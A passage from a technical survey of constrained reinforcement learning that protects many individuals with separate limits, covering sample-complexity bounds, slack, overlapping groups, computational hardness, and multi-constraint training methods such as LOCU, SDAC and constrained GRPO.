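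The first factor is the largest number of state-action pairs that an optimal policy may need. Each limit can require one extra action. In a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the factor is 1,100 for 100 people and 2,000 for 1,000 people. It reaches 10,000 at 9,000 people and then stops growing, because the policy may then need every action in every state.

The bound comes from problems built to be hard, each with many pairs of actions. The first action in a pair either earns or loses a small amount, and the records are too noisy to show which. The second action always loses half that amount. The limits let the agent take the first action no more often than the second, and cap how often it can take the second.

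A pair is still worth using if its first action earns money, because that gain is twice the loss from the second action. But the caps prevent the agent from relying on one good pair, so it has to learn which pairs are good and use all of them. Similarly, if every street had a resident with a strict limit, a delivery robot could use each street only occasionally, so it would need to know the value of many streets instead of one.

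The theorem applies only to problems with at least eight limits and three actions, so it doesn't cover adding Ben to a problem that already includes Ana. It shows that any learning method will, on some problem, either fall short on reward by the stated amount or cause violations that add up, across all the limits, to at least some constant. If 1,000 people each bear an excess of 0.001, the total is already 1, so a method that allows everyone a small excess may need less data than the formula implies.

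This is consistent with the logarithm in the simulator results, because those bounds already include a factor of |S||A|. In the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a designer using a simulator samples all 10,000 state-action pairs from the start. With good records, the agent needs to learn about fewer pairs, but this advantage shrinks as K grows.

Chen and colleagues also provide an algorithm that meets every limit with high probability. Its data requirement depends on K in the same way as the lower bound, apart from logarithms. However, the theorem also includes a factor of 1/φ², where φ is the slack per step that some policy can give everyone, and the paper's summary of the result leaves this factor out. For problems without any slack, the paper proves that even a single limit causes trouble. On some problem, any method's expected violation is at least of order

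√( |S|C* / ((1−γ)³N) )

with N records. Four times as many records can only halve this bound, and no finite number brings it to zero.

### Why small slack requires more data

The agent needs slack as a safety margin against its own estimation errors. Suppose it must stay at least Δ below every limit. It can do this by choosing randomly between two policies at the start. The first is the best policy within the limits, and the second gives every protected person a slack of at least ζ, the Slater constant. If the agent chooses the second with probability Δ/ζ, everyone has a slack of at least Δ.

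With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the mixture gives up at most

(Δ/ζ) × 1/(1−γ)

in total reward. Keeping this below ε requires a margin no larger than ε(1−γ)ζ, and the agent must then estimate people's losses at least that accurately. Since the data requirement is of order |S||A|/((1−γ)³Δ²) for an accuracy of Δ, substituting the margin gives

|S||A| / ( (1−γ)⁵ ε² ζ² ).

Vaswani and colleagues prove this rate for an agent that must not exceed its limit, along with a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. If the agent may exceed the limit by up to ε, the rate falls to |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²), the same as for a problem without limits. Strict compliance therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 1/z², where z = (1−γ)ζ is the slack per step.

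Their theorems cover one limit, but the mixing argument works for any number of people because a single policy satisfies every person's limit with a slack of ζ. Adding a person can lower ζ but cannot raise it.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same dependence for long-run averages, again with one limit. The number of samples needed grows as |S||A|(B+H)/ε² if the agent may exceed the limit by ε, and is 1/ζ² times as large if it may not. The slack ζ is already per step. B bounds the average time a policy takes to settle into its recurring states, and H bounds how much the starting state can affect a policy's accumulated reward or cost, measured relative to its long-run average.

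The upper bounds of Wei and colleagues assume a condition on how much the discounted totals vary. The matching lower bound applies to methods that spread their samples evenly over the state-action pairs. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound for methods that can choose where to sample as they learn. This bound contains H and the factor of 1/ζ², but not B. In the setting with features, Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound with the factor of 1/ζ² and conjecture that the factor is necessary.

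### Patients who share one treatment

Suppose a clinic can treat one of n patients each period. An untreated patient loses 1, a treated patient loses nothing, and no patient's expected loss may exceed 0.8 per period.

Whatever the clinic does, the losses add up to n − 1, so at least one patient has an expected loss of at least 1 − 1/n. Choosing a patient uniformly at random in every period gives every patient an expected loss of exactly 1 − 1/n, so the largest slack that all patients can have is 0.8 − (1 − 1/n), or 1/n − 0.2.

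| Patients | Expected loss of each | Slack | 1/slack² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | no finite value |
| 6 | 0.83 | −0.03 | no feasible policy |

Going from two patients to four multiplies the last factor by 36. With a union bound at δ = 5%, the same increase raises the data requirement by less than a fifth.

The clinic's problem is not hard to learn, because its managers already know what treatment does and can protect up to five patients without any data by choosing at random. The factor of 36 applies to a worst-case bound, which means that among problems of a given size, the hardest with a slack of 0.05 need about 36 times as much data as the hardest with a slack of 0.3.

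Slack shrinks here because the patients compete for one treatment. If the clinic could treat half of its patients in every period, each patient's expected loss would be 0.5, and the slack would stay at 0.3 for any even number of patients. A designer predicting how much data and computation it takes to protect more people therefore needs to know what they compete for, as well as how many there are.

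Vaswani and colleagues show that the designer doesn't need to know ζ in advance. The designer can estimate it to within a factor of two with about |S||A|/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples from a simulator, so this step also needs more samples when ζ is small. Computation grows even faster as ζ shrinks, because their algorithm solves a new unconstrained MDP in every round, and under strict compliance the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ζ⁴. By that bound, going from two patients to four would take almost 1,300 times as many rounds.

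### Learning without exceeding the limits

The previous bounds count samples from a simulator or from existing records, where mistakes during learning harm nobody. Stradi and colleagues consider an agent that learns by acting, and they don't let slack in one episode make up for a violation in another. The costs follow a fixed but unknown distribution, while an adversary may choose the reward for each episode.

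If the agent knows a policy that gives everyone positive slack, and knows its costs, it can comply from the first episode. It randomises between this safe policy and the one it wants to try. At first it assumes that the untried policy could cause everyone the largest possible loss. In the clinic, that loss is 1 and the safe policy is to choose a patient at random, so the probability p of using the safe policy must satisfy

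p(1 − 1/n) + (1 − p) × 1 ≤ 0.8.

This simplifies to p ≥ 0.2n. The clinic can experiment in up to 60% of its first periods if it has two patients, 20% if it has four, and none if it has five. As the agent gathers data, it can replace the worst-case assumption with its confidence bounds and experiment more. But the person with the least room under their limit always determines how much it can experiment, so one more patient with a strict limit can slow learning for everyone.

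If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the agent has to search for one first. One part of the algorithm proposes policies, while another puts weight on the limits that these policies violate most. The agent violates some limits during the search, but the search's length has a bound that doesn't depend on how long the agent operates afterwards. This bound is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the Slater constant in Stradi and colleagues' notation. They note that a slightly better learning algorithm for the search would improve this to 1/ρ².

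The third option is to assume only that the limits can be met and to accept some violations throughout learning. The total violation of any one limit then grows no faster than √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the average per episode falls towards zero. This bound depends on the number of limits only through a logarithm and doesn't depend on the slack.

Stradi and colleagues prove that if a method always keeps its total violation growing more slowly than √T, then on some problem its total shortfall in reward must be at least of order √T/ρ. Bringing the average shortfall below ε then takes at least on the order of 1/(ρ²ε²) episodes, which is the same dependence on slack as in the simulator. The proof uses a problem with one state and one limit, so this difficulty can arise without many limits, although having many limits can cause it by reducing the slack.

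### Very large numbers of overlapping groups

Protecting several groups separately doesn't guarantee protection for people who belong to more than one. Suppose an agency distributes four units of aid in a city with a northern and a southern half. Disabled people in the south receive two units, non-disabled people in the north receive two, and everyone else receives nothing. North and south each receive two units, as do disabled and non-disabled people. Separate limits on these four groups would not detect that disabled people in the north receive nothing.

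Eaton and colleagues therefore set a limit for every combination of attributes. With d attributes there are 2^d combinations, or about a million for 20 attributes, which is too many for an algorithm to keep a separate multiplier for each. In their model, each state belongs to some of the groups, and each of those groups receives the reward the agent earns there. The agent maximises its total reward subject to each group's expected reward V_g being at least α. If the reward measures benefits to people, this sets a minimum expected benefit for each group, and a maximum loss can be set in the same way.

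They treat the problem as a repeated game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which chooses the weights on the groups. In its simplest form, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner finds the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary MDP.
2. The regulator finds the group that is furthest below its minimum.
3. The regulator puts a weight of C on that group and none on the others. If every group receives its minimum, all the weights are zero.

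In the next round, reward earned in the chosen group's states is multiplied by 1 + C, which draws the learner towards those states. If the regulator always responded to the latest policy, it could jump back and forth between groups, so the algorithms with proven rates base the regulator's choice on all the rounds so far and add some random noise. The averages of the two sides' choices then approach an equilibrium, in which the learner can't do much better against the regulator's weights and the regulator can't find weights that hurt the learner much more.

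The algorithm uses an oracle, a procedure that the theory assumes to be available, so it doesn't have to list the groups. Given a number for each state, the oracle returns the group whose states have the smallest total. The running time depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. When d attributes define 2^d groups, this logarithm is proportional to d, so with 20 attributes the running time depends on 20 rather than on the roughly one million groups they define.

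For problems small enough to list every state, the guarantee requires at least

max( 32C²|S|⁶/e², (2C²/e²) ln(2M/δ) )

rounds, where M is the number of groups and e is the permitted error in the regulator's choices. With 100 states, |S|⁶ is a trillion. The logarithm for a million groups and δ = 5% is about 18. In this guarantee, the number of groups adds almost nothing because the number of states already adds so much.

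To handle larger problems, Eaton and colleagues assume that the groups have a small separator set, meaning a set of states that includes, for any two groups, at least one state that belongs to one group and not the other. For example, suppose there are d attributes and each group consists of the states that have every attribute on some list. The d states that each lack exactly one attribute then form a separator set, because the state that lacks only attribute j belongs to a group if and only if j is not on the group's list.

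The algorithm then needs random noise for d states instead of all of them, and the number of rounds no longer depends on |S|. The leading term grows as d^1.5 ln M, or as d^2.5 for combinations of d attributes. Going from 20 attributes to 40 raises the number of groups from about a million to about a trillion but multiplies this term by less than six.

The method for groups without a small separator set is fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. It is easy to program, and Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges. Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that convergence can take exponentially long if an adversary breaks ties.

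### What the results on groups show about individuals

The experiment by Eaton and colleagues tests fictitious play, not the algorithms with fast guarantees. An agent moves around a small network and earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step depending on how many connections its current node has. The nodes form three non-overlapping groups based on their number of connections. Without limits, the agent goes to a well-connected node and stays there. With a minimum of 0.04 per step for each group, fictitious play met all three limits after a few rounds.

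Ignoring the time spent moving, this minimum forces the agent to spend at least 40% of its time in the first group and 20% in the second, which lowers its reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. The highest minimum all three groups could receive is about 0.055, which leaves very little room above 0.04. The result is encouraging for problems with small slack, but an ordinary method with three multipliers could have handled the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that the approach works with a million groups.

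The definition of a group's reward also makes many of the limits redundant. Eaton and colleagues add up the reward earned in a group's states without dividing by the number of states or people. Since rewards are never negative, a subgroup can't receive more than the group that contains it. If all groups have the same minimum, a policy that meets it for the smallest groups also meets it for the larger groups that contain them. In the experiment, one group was a single node, and the agent had to visit it far more often than any other. The framework lets a designer avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each group.

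Individual harms are harder to fit into a framework with only one reward function. If Ana and Ben share the robot's single state, they receive the same amount whichever route it takes. To represent their different losses, the designer would have to add states, such as one for the robot being outside Ana's house and another for it being outside Ben's. A route that harmed them both by different amounts would need further states.

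The assumed oracle is also less useful for individuals. It can search a huge number of groups efficiently only if their definitions have some structure. If each person has an arbitrary cost function, the oracle must check everyone. But a designer can list even a million people and use the same runs to compute the estimates for all of them. The work per round is then proportional to K, which is manageable. The remaining question is how the number of rounds grows.

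That depends on how the algorithm changes the multipliers. Standard guarantees for the additive update used in dual descent have an error of order √(K/T) after T rounds. Chen and colleagues instead multiply each price by a factor that rises with the violation, roughly

λ_i ← λ_i × exp( η(J_i − b_i) ),

and scale all the prices down if their sum exceeds a cap. The error from the prices is then of order √(ln K/T). For 1,000 people, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy contains a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000. A price that starts at zero would stay there, so the algorithm has to start with a positive price for everyone.

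### Average limits and fixed plans

Once the designer knows the transitions and the costs, computing a policy that meets limits on expected losses remains easy as limits are added. Each person adds only one inequality to the linear program, so its solution time grows polynomially in K. The computation does not stay this easy if the robot must follow a fixed plan, or if the limits apply to the losses that people actually suffer.

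Suppose the robot has a list of deliveries and must make each one once, by the left or the right route. Exactly three of the deliveries can affect each resident. For each of these three, the resident loses 1 if the robot takes a particular route and nothing if it takes the other. No resident's total loss may exceed 2.

If the robot tosses a fair coin for every delivery, each resident's expected loss is 1.5. All the limits on expected losses therefore hold with a slack of at least 0.5, however many residents there are.

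A fixed plan has to spare every resident at least once. Finding one is the same problem as 3-satisfiability, which is NP-complete, with deliveries as the variables and residents as the clauses. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve it efficiently for every number of residents. Relaxing the limits slightly doesn't make the problem easier, because totals are whole numbers, so a plan that keeps everyone at or below 2.9 also keeps them at or below 2.

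So no approximation method, including the one in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, can stay efficient as the number of people grows without bound, unless P = NP.

The difficulty comes from the number of residents, not the number of deliveries. With K residents, at most 3K deliveries matter, and a computer can try every combination of routes for those. That means at most 32,768 combinations for five residents, but there could be more than 10^45 for 50 residents.

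If the number of residents, K, is 7 or less, there is also always a plan that keeps everyone within their limit. Under the coin tosses, each resident loses 3 with probability 1/8, so the expected number of residents over their limit is K/8. This is below 1, so at least one outcome of the tosses leaves nobody over the limit. With eight residents, there may be no such plan. For example, suppose three deliveries affect all eight residents, and each resident objects to a different one of the eight combinations of routes. Every plan then gives exactly one resident a loss of 3.

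The same hardness applies to finding a randomised policy if nobody may ever lose more than 2. Every plan such a policy might carry out must meet all the limits, so finding the policy means finding at least one plan that meets them. A planner could instead include each person's running loss in the state, but the number of combinations of losses grows exponentially with K, as it does for chance constraints.

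Many practical problems are easier because most people don't affect each other's limits. Suppose the city has 100 districts with seven residents each, and no delivery affects people in more than one district. The robot can then plan for each district separately, checking at most about 2.1 million combinations per district, or 210 million for all 700 limits. If the districts share a battery or a deadline, their plans depend on each other, and the designer first has to decide how much of the shared resource each district may use.

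## Training neural policies under many limits

When a neural policy is trained from samples, each protected person's limit adds an estimate of their future loss, a gradient for reducing it, and a multiplier. The estimates can be wrong, and the gradients and multipliers can conflict.

### One cost critic per person

Training changes the network's parameters a little at a time, and the algorithm has to predict how a change will affect each person's total loss. It usually relies on a cost critic for each person.

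A single critic for the penalised reward would need less compute, but its estimates go out of date whenever a multiplier changes. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that after a large change in the multipliers, such a critic must relearn its whole value function, which is slow. A single critic also can't show whose loss has risen. Separate estimates for each person remain valid when the multipliers change, so the algorithm can reuse them with the new multipliers.

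Training 1,000 separate networks would be wasteful, because each would have to learn again how the robot moves around the city. One alternative is a shared network with one output per person. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train a team simulator that predicts each agent's cost in a similar way. However, they limit only the team's mean cost, and note that each agent's limit would need its own multiplier.

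Errors in the critics matter more as K grows. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, warn that with several constraints the likelihood of an incorrect policy gradient grows exponentially. More precisely, if the errors are independent, the probability that every gradient is right shrinks exponentially with K. If each person's gradient has a 1% chance of pointing the wrong way, all are right 90% of the time for ten people, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

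The effect of critic errors on the policy also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Suppose 100 people each have a multiplier of 1, and each critic is typically wrong by 0.1. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the penalised score shifts by about 1. If every critic underestimates harm for the same reason, the score shifts by about 10. Critics that share a network need less computation, but their errors are more likely to be correlated.

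Kim, Lee and Oh try to reduce the bias in each critic. When a critic learns from one observed step and its own estimate of the rest, the errors in that estimate carry over into what it learns. Learning from longer stretches of experience reduces this bias but adds noise, so their method blends stretches of different lengths.

### Gradients that cancel or duplicate each other

Suppose the robot's policy has only two parameters. The gradient of Ana's loss is (3, 1), so her loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first parameter and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. Ben's gradient is (−3, 1). Increasing the first parameter harms Ana and helps Ben, while increasing the second harms both.

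If Ana and Ben both have a multiplier of 1, their gradients add up to (0, 2). A step of size η in the opposite direction lowers each person's loss by 2η. Following Ana's gradient alone would lower her loss by 10η, but Ben's gradient cancels most of that correction, so the update is weak even if both are far above their limits.

If Ana's multiplier is 2 and Ben's is 1, the weighted sum is (3, 3). The step lowers Ana's loss by 12η but raises Ben's by 6η, even though his limit may also be violated.

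Now suppose nine of Ana's neighbours have the same gradient as her, and everyone's multiplier is 1. The sum is (27, 11), and the step raises Ben's loss by 70η. Ana and these neighbours all need the same correction, but the algorithm counts it ten times.

Lim and Yoo give the general formula. If g_i is the gradient of person i's loss, the squared length of the combined correction is

Σ_i λ_i² |g_i|² + 2 Σ_{i<j} λ_i λ_j (g_i · g_j).

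The last term is negative when the gradients oppose each other and positive when they point in similar directions. For Ana and Ben, with multipliers of 1, the formula gives 10 + 10 − 16 = 4, which is the squared length of (0, 2).

Nearly parallel gradients also cause trouble for trust-region methods, which check the limits directly. Suppose Ana's gradient is (1, 0), Cara's is (1, 0.01), and each has a slack of 0.1. If both limits bind, the update (x, y) has to satisfy

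x = 0.1 and x + 0.01y = 0.1,

so it is (0.1, 0). If the critic overestimates Cara's slack by only 0.01, the solution jumps to (0.1, 1). A tiny error has produced a large change in a parameter that barely affects either of them.

Measuring costs on different scales also distorts the sum. If the designer measures Ana's delays in seconds and Ben's in minutes, the same delay produces a gradient 60 times as large for Ana. Smaller multipliers for Ana can compensate, but the algorithm has to find them by trial and error.

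### Multipliers that lag and overshoot

A multiplier rises only after someone's loss has exceeded their limit, and the network then needs time to respond. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tests, with simulated robots under a tight speed limit, the multiplier rose too slowly for the team to meet the limit. A step size ten times as large fixed the problem but lowered the reward. Too heavy a penalty causes a different failure. In battles from the game StarCraft, the agents avoided combat and won nothing when casualties were weighted five times as heavily as reward.

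Similar limits make overshooting worse. In a version of the delivery robot example without Ben or route B, ten residents each lose 4 whenever the robot takes route A. Each has a limit of 1, and the step size is 0.5. After one trip, each multiplier rises by 1.5, so their sum rises from 0 to 15, although a sum of 2 would be enough to make route A no better than route C. The robot then takes route C for three rounds while the sum falls back to zero, and takes route A again. With Ana alone, her multiplier would soon settle into a cycle between 1.5 and 3.

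Ten identical limits therefore act like one limit with a step size ten times as large. The designer could reduce the step size for the street, but would need to know that its residents' losses rise and fall together. Reducing it for everyone would delay protection for a person with unusual needs.

PID control can damp these swings, but Lim and Yoo found it hard to tune. They tried 30 combinations of its settings, with five runs each, on a task with three limits. Only a narrow range of settings kept the robot reasonably close to its boundary limit.

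### Earlier remedies

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that removes some gradients before each update. The method compares gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two limits are redundant if their gradients' similarity is above one threshold and conflicting if it is below another. In the paper's driving example, staying in lane and avoiding a collision are redundant for the current policy, while staying in lane conflicts with keeping up a minimum speed.

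The algorithm puts the limits in random order and keeps the first. It keeps each later limit only if that limit neither duplicates nor conflicts with one already kept. It then picks one of the kept limits at random, takes its gradient and multiplier, and scales the gradient by the fraction of limits kept.

Suppose Ben's gradient is perpendicular to those of Ana and her nine neighbours. The algorithm keeps Ben's gradient and one of the other ten, and picks each half the time, so the ten no longer outweigh his. With the original gradients, however, the similarity between Ana's and Ben's is −0.8. If this counts as a conflict, the algorithm keeps only whichever gradient comes first, and Ben's determines only one update in 11. With equal multipliers, the average update is then much smaller than the plain sum but points in the same direction, so Ben gains influence only when his multiplier grows.

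Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining cost gradient, but the bound includes a term proportional to the average number of limits removed. More training doesn't reduce this term, so the guarantee weakens as the algorithm discards more people's gradients.

They tested the method on simulated robots that had to follow a circle or reach a goal, with separate limits on collisions or leaving the permitted area, on high speed, and on low speed. They report better reward and safety, and that the method scales well with the number of constraints. In Lim and Yoo's later tests, policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to follow the circle reliably with or without gradient shaping.

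Kim, Lee and Oh use all the gradients at once. Their algorithm, SDAC, handles the case in which no policy within the trust region meets every limit. A common approach is to choose one violated limit and reduce that loss. SDAC instead looks for the smallest change d that meets a target for everyone:

minimise ½ dᵀHd subject to g_i · d + c_i ≤ 0 for every person i,

where H measures how strongly a parameter change affects the policy's choices. The number c_i is the reduction that person i needs, including a small margin, and it is negative if the person has slack to spare.

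Suppose Ana's and Ben's losses must each fall by 0.1 and H treats both parameters equally. The solution is (0, −0.1), which lowers both losses by 0.1. If this change is too large for the trust region, SDAC shortens it. SDAC also caps each c_i at the most that one update could achieve for that person alone, so that people with large gradients don't dominate the update.

Kim, Lee and Oh prove that this reaches a feasible policy in finitely many steps, but they assume convex constraints and a small enough trust region. Neural policies generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. In walking tasks with several limits, SDAC satisfied all of them in about half as many steps as the next-best method.

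### How LOCU combines many limits

The method that Lim and Yoo call LOCU tries to find out which limits matter for the next update and how many different directions they involve. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the reward and of each person's loss, adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. These are called natural gradients.
2. Set aside every limit that cannot bind within the trust region.
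3. Group nearly parallel gradients and choose one representative for each group.
4. Turn the reward gradient and the representatives into perpendicular directions.
5. Find the best change in those directions that respects the trust region and every limit still under consideration. If someone's limit is violated, take a recovery step instead.

**Screening.** If ν_i is the length of person i's gradient and R the radius of the trust region, one update can raise that person's loss by at most about ν_i R. LOCU can therefore ignore the limit for this update if

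b_i − J_i ≥ ν_i R.

In one experimental setting, R is about 0.045. Ana's gradient of (3, 1) has a length of about 3.2, so LOCU can ignore her limit if her slack is at least 0.14. This relies on a linear approximation of her loss. LOCU also ignores the limits of people whose gradients are almost zero, even if those limits are violated, because a small change to the policy would barely change their losses.

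LOCU groups people whose gradients point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Each group is represented by the person with the least slack relative to the length of their gradient. LOCU still enforces the limits of everyone else in the group, so merging reduces the number of directions the update can use without removing any limits.

This can go wrong if a group forms through a chain of similar people. With a threshold of 0.95, gradients up to about 18 degrees apart count as nearly parallel. Six people whose gradients are spaced 18 degrees apart would form one group, even though the first and last gradients are perpendicular. LOCU would represent all six with a single direction, in addition to the reward's direction, and might be unable to correct some of their losses. Such chains become more likely as the number of people grows.

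**Perpendicular directions.** The usual method, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first direction and makes each later one perpendicular to those before it. The result depends on the order, so someone would have to decide whether Ana or Ben comes first. LOCU uses Löwdin's method, which adjusts all the directions together. For example, two gradients of equal length that are 60 degrees apart each turn outwards by 15 degrees. When Lim and Yoo added noise to the agent's observations, Gram–Schmidt did better with the limits in one favourable order, but generally worse with a random or reversed order.

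**Recovery.** When several limits are violated, LOCU computes the shortest weighted average of the gradients of the violated losses, using non-negative weights that add up to 1, and moves in the opposite direction. For Ana and Ben, the weights are 1/2 each, the average is (0, 1), and moving in the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses equally. Unless the average is zero, a small enough step in this direction lowers every violated loss.

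LOCU also prevents the recovery step from pushing satisfied limits into violation, again according to the straight-line approximation. But this can make someone else's violation worse. Suppose Cara is exactly at her limit and her gradient is (1, −1). The step that would help Ana and Ben would put Cara over her limit, so LOCU moves in the direction (−1, −1) instead. Ana's loss falls by about 2.8R, but Ben's rises by about 1.4R. No small change could have helped both Ana and Ben without raising Cara's loss.

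For K people, LOCU computes K + 1 natural gradients per update, each of which took ten rounds of an iterative solver in the experiments. It also compares every pair of people, which takes on the order of K² operations. At that rate, 1,000 people would require about 10,000 solver rounds and half a million pairwise comparisons per update. Screening doesn't avoid the gradient computations, because LOCU uses every person's gradient to determine which limits it can ignore.

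Parallel hardware considerably reduces the training time that extra limits add. In an ordinary implementation, training took about 17 minutes with two limits and 25 minutes with nine. In a parallel implementation on a similar task, it took 10 minutes 19 seconds with six limits and 10 minutes 44 seconds with 15. Extra limits would add more time once the computations for everyone no longer fitted on the hardware at once.

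### Tests with 3, 6 and 18 constraints

Lim and Yoo tested three constraints, on balance, body height and the timing of steps, in the same walking tasks that Kim, Cho and colleagues used. LOCU and the SDAC update earned the highest rewards while meeting all three limits, so LOCU had no clear advantage over SDAC on these tasks.

The difference appeared in a task with six constraints. The two-legged robot had to reach a series of goals, with added limits on speed, contact with hazards and energy use. At the start, body tilt and height exceeded their limits by a factor of about 30. SDAC's update gave large weights to some limits where they achieved little, and almost none to the limits that most needed correction. Replacing its solver helped only partly, although the new solver flagged just two of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate. Lim and Yoo conclude that most of the trouble came from the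 badly scaled problem itself. When they used the new solver with LOCU's perpendicular directions, the results were close to LOCU's.

They also tested LOCU with parts removed. Training was slower without the perpendicular directions. When they also removed screening and merging, some runs ended with less than half of the full method's reward.

In the largest test, which had 18 constraints, LOCU earned about the same reward as in the six-constraint task and met every limit by the end of training. In the first fifth of training, an average of 9.5 limits remained after screening, and merging reduced them to 5.7 directions. In the last fifth, the averages were 4.9 limits and 2.8 directions. The number of remaining limits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

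But 12 of the 18 constraints were looser copies of the other six. For example, the original task penalised the robot for tilting more than 15 degrees, and the new versions did so at 20 and 25 degrees. A robot that stays below 15 degrees also stays below the others. The test therefore shows that LOCU can cope with redundant limits, which matters if many people live on the same street, but not that it can protect 18 people with different needs. The gradients of those people's limits could point in 18 different directions, leaving nothing to merge, and LOCU would have to rely on most of the limits having enough slack.

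LOCU also has no guarantee of reaching the best policy overall.

### How normalisation distorts the multipliers

Some training methods don't use critics. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers use to train language models, generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer's advantage shows how much better or worse it did than the others. This removes the need to train a separate critic for each person.

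Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the order of operations matters when there are limits. The obvious approach is to compute the penalised reward for each answer and then normalise it. If σ_i is the standard deviation of person i's cost within the group and σ_S that of the penalised reward, the effective weight on person i's normalised cost is

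λ_i σ_i / σ_S.

σ_S depends on everyone's costs and multipliers, so changing Ben's multiplier also affects the effective weight on Ana's loss. Suppose that for one prompt, Ana's and Ben's costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward doesn't vary. With both multipliers at 1, Ana's effective weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If Ben's multiplier rises to 3, hers falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32.

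Dividing by σ_S scales every term for a given prompt by the same factor, so their proportions within that prompt stay the same. But Ben's multiplier doesn't affect a second prompt in which only the reward varies. Across the two prompts, Ana's loss now counts for less than half as much relative to the reward, although her multiplier hasn't changed.

Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. Ana's effective weight is then λ_A, whatever happens to Ben's. They acknowledge that this changes the original objective. If all of Ana's losses became ten times as large, her normalised costs would stay the same, so her multiplier is no longer the weight on each unit of loss. Severity would have to affect training through her limit and her multiplier. Their experiments avoid this issue by counting only whether a violation occurred.

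Rare harms are again a problem. If 1% of answers harm Ana, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain none that harm her, so those groups provide no information about how to avoid harming her.

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two approaches in a gridworld with separate 1% limits on stepping in lava and running low on battery. Normalising the combined score drove both rates almost to zero, even with small multipliers. Normalising separately made training more stable and let the rates rise towards their limits.

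They then trained a vision-language model to plan routes for a car, aiming for 99% compliance with three rules. The table compares its results on difficult real scenes with those of a PPO method that uses a critic.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, combined before normalising | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
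| GRPO, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

Separate normalisation improved compliance with all three rules, but compliance didn't quite reach 99% on any of them. On synthetic scenes that required the car to correct its course, the overall score rose from 0.436 to 0.516, compared with 0.536 for PPO. During training, the model learned to stay on the drivable area within about 1,000 steps, but its collision record then got worse, and the multiplier for collisions rose sharply at around step 2,500.

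In the last experiment, language models solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, normalising separately raised correctness from 73.1% to 88.7%, while the average answer grew from 120 to 257 tokens. PPO reached 89.1% correctness. These experiments had at most three limits each, and no limit applied to harm to an individual person.

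### Estimating a new person's loss cheaply

If Cara moves into the district, a designer who uses an ordinary cost critic has to train the critic to predict her future losses. Girstl and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation because it separates where the robot goes from how much harm it does there.

A successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. This resembles the occupancy measure, but it starts from a particular state and action. In large problems, a list of features φ(s,a) takes the place of individual states, and the network learns their expected discounted total:

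M(s,a) = E[ φ(s_0,a_0) + γ φ(s_1,a_1) + γ² φ(s_2,a_2) + … ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a.

If person i's cost at each step is approximately a weighted sum of the features, w_i · φ(s,a), then their expected future loss is approximately w_i · M(s,a). M is the same for everyone, so to add Cara, the designer only has to fit her weights w to examples of what she loses at individual steps. With 100 features, the designer fits 100 new numbers instead of training a new critic.

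The estimate applies only to the current policy. If Cara's limit makes the robot use different streets, M has to change too. The features must also capture whatever harms her. If they record the robot's position but not its noise, no set of weights can represent a loss that depends on noise. The savings are greatest when the robot harms many people in similar ways, because the same few features then cover them all.

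Girstl and colleagues tested the idea in a small gridworld with a single cost limit. With one room, two standard methods with PID multipliers reached the goal safely in more than 80% of attempts, compared with about 70% for the new method. The new method did better than the others in larger layouts, succeeding in more than 60% of attempts with two rooms and more than 30% with three. However, the researchers had tuned their own method and left most of the others at default settings.

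They then moved the harmful areas. The agent quickly adapted its route after refitting only the reward and cost weights. In a harder test, the safe route ran through areas that had previously been harmful. The agent still found a way through, but pretraining its features on random observations of the whole grid generally helped. Without this pretraining, it had little information about places it had learned to avoid. A robot that has always avoided Cara's street may have the same problem when estimating her loss there.

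### Minimum rates for wireless users

Wireless networks are the closest practical case to having a separate limit for each of many people. A transmitter can give its user a faster connection by using more power, but this interferes with other users' connections. The aim is to maximise a measure such as the total data rate while giving every user at least a minimum average rate. A user's loss is the amount by which their average rate falls short of that minimum.

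*State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (2022) uses state augmentation like that of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The policy takes one multiplier per user as an input. The paper proves that the policy's decisions meet the users' requirements if the neural network can approximate the ideal policy closely enough.

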